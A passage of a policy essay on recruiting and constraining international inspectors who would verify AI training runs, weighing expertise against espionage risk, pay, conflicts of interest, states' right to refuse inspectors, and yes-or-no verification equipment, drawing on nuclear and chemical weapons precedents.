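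Managed access can stop inspectors from copying a model's parameters, but it is less effective at protecting ideas that can be stated in a sentence. An experienced inspector might learn which mixture of data failed, or how a team kept its chips busy while they exchanged results. Suppose the inspector learned a method that raises chip utilisation from 30% to 40%. On a training run of 10²⁶ operations, using chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the method would save about 23 million chip-hours, or $46 million at $2 an hour.

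The experience that helps an inspector notice implausibly low utilisation also helps them understand why another team's utilisation is high. Someone who had never tuned a cluster might see the method behind it in a log and not recognise its significance.

### A competitor or a peer

An American developer might well object to an inspector from Switzerland's Apertus project. The project's models lag well behind the best American ones, so its engineers would have a lot to learn from a visit. The developer would also worry about where the inspector would work next, since engineers who worked on France's and the Emirates' national models have gone on to join or found AI companies.

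But ignorant inspectors are a risk to the developer too. They might mistake an ordinary fault for fraud, and an honest developer could spend weeks defending itself. A developer that has kept to the rules should want inspectors who can tell the two apart.

Reciprocity can also discourage spying, because a state with valuable clusters knows that if its inspectors steal secrets, foreign inspectors may steal its own in return. This worked reasonably well between two states that built missiles, but it would restrain a state with a small AI programme less, because that state has fewer secrets to lose. Apertus publishes its methods, so it could hardly use a stolen one unnoticed, but publishing the stolen method would also reveal it to everyone else.

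A respected engineer is most useful when both governments want to settle a technical disagreement. A state hiding a violation can attack the inspector's nationality however good the analysis is. Inspectors from countries with mid-sized AI programmes may therefore have an advantage over those from the leading AI powers. They know enough to understand the records, but their governments have too little computing power to exploit much of what they might learn. This advantage would disappear if the inspected state expected them to pass everything they learned to a more powerful ally.

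### Inspectors from states without a programme

A state that trains no models has less to gain from stealing training methods, but its inspectors could still sell them to others. The Office of Technology Assessment worried that an inspector might come across a valuable secret by chance and offer it to a former employer or another company.

Inspectors without expertise in training AI models would have more trouble defending their conclusions. The host could say, sometimes correctly, that they had mistaken an ordinary fault for a violation. If they brought in experts from an ally, the host might treat the whole team as that ally's agents. The inspectors would have less difficulty counting chips or checking seals.

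Kalkar and colleagues recommend proficiency tests for evaluators like those used in forensic science, with some simulated cases hidden among their normal work. Evaluators could then demonstrate their skill regardless of where they have worked. An AI inspectorate could test all its inspectors on the same set of training records, some of them altered, and show every government the scores. A state would then find it harder to call a high-scoring inspector ignorant. But the criteria and institutions needed to certify AI evaluators do not exist yet.

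States without model builders could also contribute from outside the data centre. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess nuclear programmes. One is a database that automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and other public material, and is updated twice a day. Each analyst spends between five minutes and an hour a day checking the items for their assigned countries.

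Krawec rates a similar database for AI as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without permission from governments or developers. She rates compulsory lists of all the hardware in a data centre as much less feasible for now, because no international body has the power to demand them. A public database could reveal an unexplained shipment of chips or an undeclared data centre, but a government might still need to send an expert to learn what the chips were computing.

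### Pay and ties to AI companies

Experts who could inspect AI are scarce, and AI companies pay them well. Inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Senior engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors also have fewer well-paid alternatives in private industry than AI experts do.

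Governments could close part of this gap at modest cost. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. Paying that many AI inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, less than the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Persuading member states to pay inspectors several times as much as other international officials would be harder. An inspectorate could instead pay high salaries only to the few people who need recent experience of large training runs.

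The OPCW also limits inspectors to seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. With 100 inspectors, such a limit means replacing at least 14 a year on average. In AI, some turnover would keep the staff's knowledge current, but the inspectorate would also lose people who know how operators have tried to mislead it.

Former company engineers bring current knowledge, but they also bring friendships and assumptions from their old jobs, and some own shares in the company. Kalkar and colleagues report that the small pool of qualified AI evaluators overlaps heavily with the staff of leading developers and their contractors. They cite a warning that people who move in the same social circles and have similar ideas about risk may fail to challenge one another.

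Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI before founding a nonprofit institute that calls for independent audits of AI companies. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Fortune, 2026), he said his time at OpenAI had taught him how far companies write their own rules. A former insider can be a well-informed critic, but people outside the company have to judge whether that person has really become independent, and a rival government is unlikely to assume that an American insider has.

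Kalkar and colleagues endorse barring evaluators from assessing a company if they or a close family member own shares in it, and from selling advice to the companies they assess. Such rules address financial conflicts of interest more easily than loyalty. Engineers from a publicly funded model programme would be less likely to own such shares than people hired from the leading companies, but they might still feel loyal to their country's AI industry.

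### Choosing and restricting inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each state see the list of inspectors and refuse anyone it distrusts. A refusal takes effect only after 30 days, so a state cannot use it to stop a team already on its way. The right to refuse inspectors reassures governments, but they could also use it to exclude the most capable ones.

If an AI inspectorate had 100 inspectors, 20 of whom had run large training jobs, a randomly chosen team of five would have a 68% chance of including at least one of those 20. If a state refused 15 of the 20, the chance would fall to 27%, even though the state had accepted 85% of the inspectors. The inspectorate could choose its teams deliberately, but it would have only five experienced people left to send. A limit on refusals would help, as would a rule that each refused expert be replaced by another with similar experience.

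Kalkar and colleagues describe how banks before the 2008 financial crisis took their securities from one rating agency to another until they got the grade they wanted. A state that could refuse any number of inspectors could similarly keep refusing until it got lenient ones.

Multinational teams make it harder for one government to control a finding. An inspectorate could pair a Chinese or American model builder with engineers from countries that compete with neither. But larger teams expose the site's secrets to more people, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that inspectors might leak information simply by discussing their work with one another. The team leader could let only one or two members read the most sensitive logs, but the others would then have to rely on their account.

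Another remedy is to restrict the jobs inspectors can take afterwards. In 1993, some analysts wanted chemical inspectors to stay out of private industry for at least five years. An AI engineer who could earn $500,000 a year would give up $2.5 million over five years, minus whatever another job paid, and would return with badly outdated skills. A shorter ban might protect almost as much, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Paying a former inspector $130,000 a year during a two-year ban would cost $260,000.

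Others suggested the chemical inspectorate should recruit nobody from industry and train its own staff from the beginning, so that the staff would be loyal first to the inspectorate. The Office of Technology Assessment thought permanent careers would also reduce the temptation to spy, because inspectors would worry less about their next job. An AI inspectorate could train recruits at public computing centres, where they would see real faults without joining a company, but they would still need years to gain the experience a former company engineer already has.

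Punishment is a weaker safeguard. The head of the chemical inspectorate can lift the legal immunity of an inspector who seriously breaches confidentiality, but this achieves little unless a government has the inspector in custody and wants to prosecute. A state that has broken the treaty might also invent an accusation of spying to frighten an honest inspector.

None of these rules changes how difficult the inspection is, but some would make it harder to find inspectors who can do it, because they exclude people or make the job less attractive.

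### Equipment that needs less judgement on site

Governments can also reduce what inspectors have to see. In chemical inspections, a company may ask that tests on its samples show only whether chemicals covered by the treaty are present. A check on an AI training run could similarly report only whether a repeated calculation matched the developer's record. An inspector reading the result would not need to understand the training method and would have little opportunity to steal it.

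A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so 1,000 answers reveal at most 125 bytes, far too little to leak a model's parameters. But a spy who could choose the questions freely would need only 20 answers to identify one value out of a million, which might be enough to find an important training setting. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions beforehand, with advice from people who know which settings are valuable.

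Someone also has to decide what happens after a "no". Suppose the verifier repeats 230 stretches of an honest training run, and rounding or faulty hardware causes 1% of honest stretches to fail. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99²³⁰ ≈ 90%

If every failure of a yes-or-no test counted as a violation, most honest developers would be wrongly accused. If developers were instead allowed to explain failures, the inspectorate would need an expert to judge the explanations, and that expert would probably need access to the logs the test was meant to protect. Such a test can still make experts unnecessary in routine inspections, so that they are needed only for unusual results.

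Permanent monitoring equipment has a similar effect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. They suggest making continuous monitoring the main check on AI and sending inspectors when it detects an anomaly. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to accuse a powerful state or its ally. The system's designers would have to decide in advance which anomalies were serious enough, which an experienced inspector might otherwise judge on the spot.

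Both sides have to trust the equipment itself. Amodo, which builds such equipment, argues that the equipment would let the United States and China slow AI development without naively trusting one another. But the Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 that monitors in chemical plants might be vulnerable to tampering, though it thought a few could make inspections less intrusive.

Britain and Norway guarded against tampering by designing their radiation detector together. Shih and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, likewise discuss how the United States and China could develop verification tools that both trust. Joint design takes time, requires capable engineers on both sides, and can reveal which kinds of cheating each country knows how to detect. A state without such engineers would have to accept another country's assurance that the device worked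 as claimed.

Jointly built equipment and yes-or-no tests move much of the expert work from inspection to design. This makes espionage easier to control, because designers can test a device on their own cluster without entering a rival's data centre. A state with a national model programme could lend its engineers for the design work even if other governments would refuse them as inspectors.
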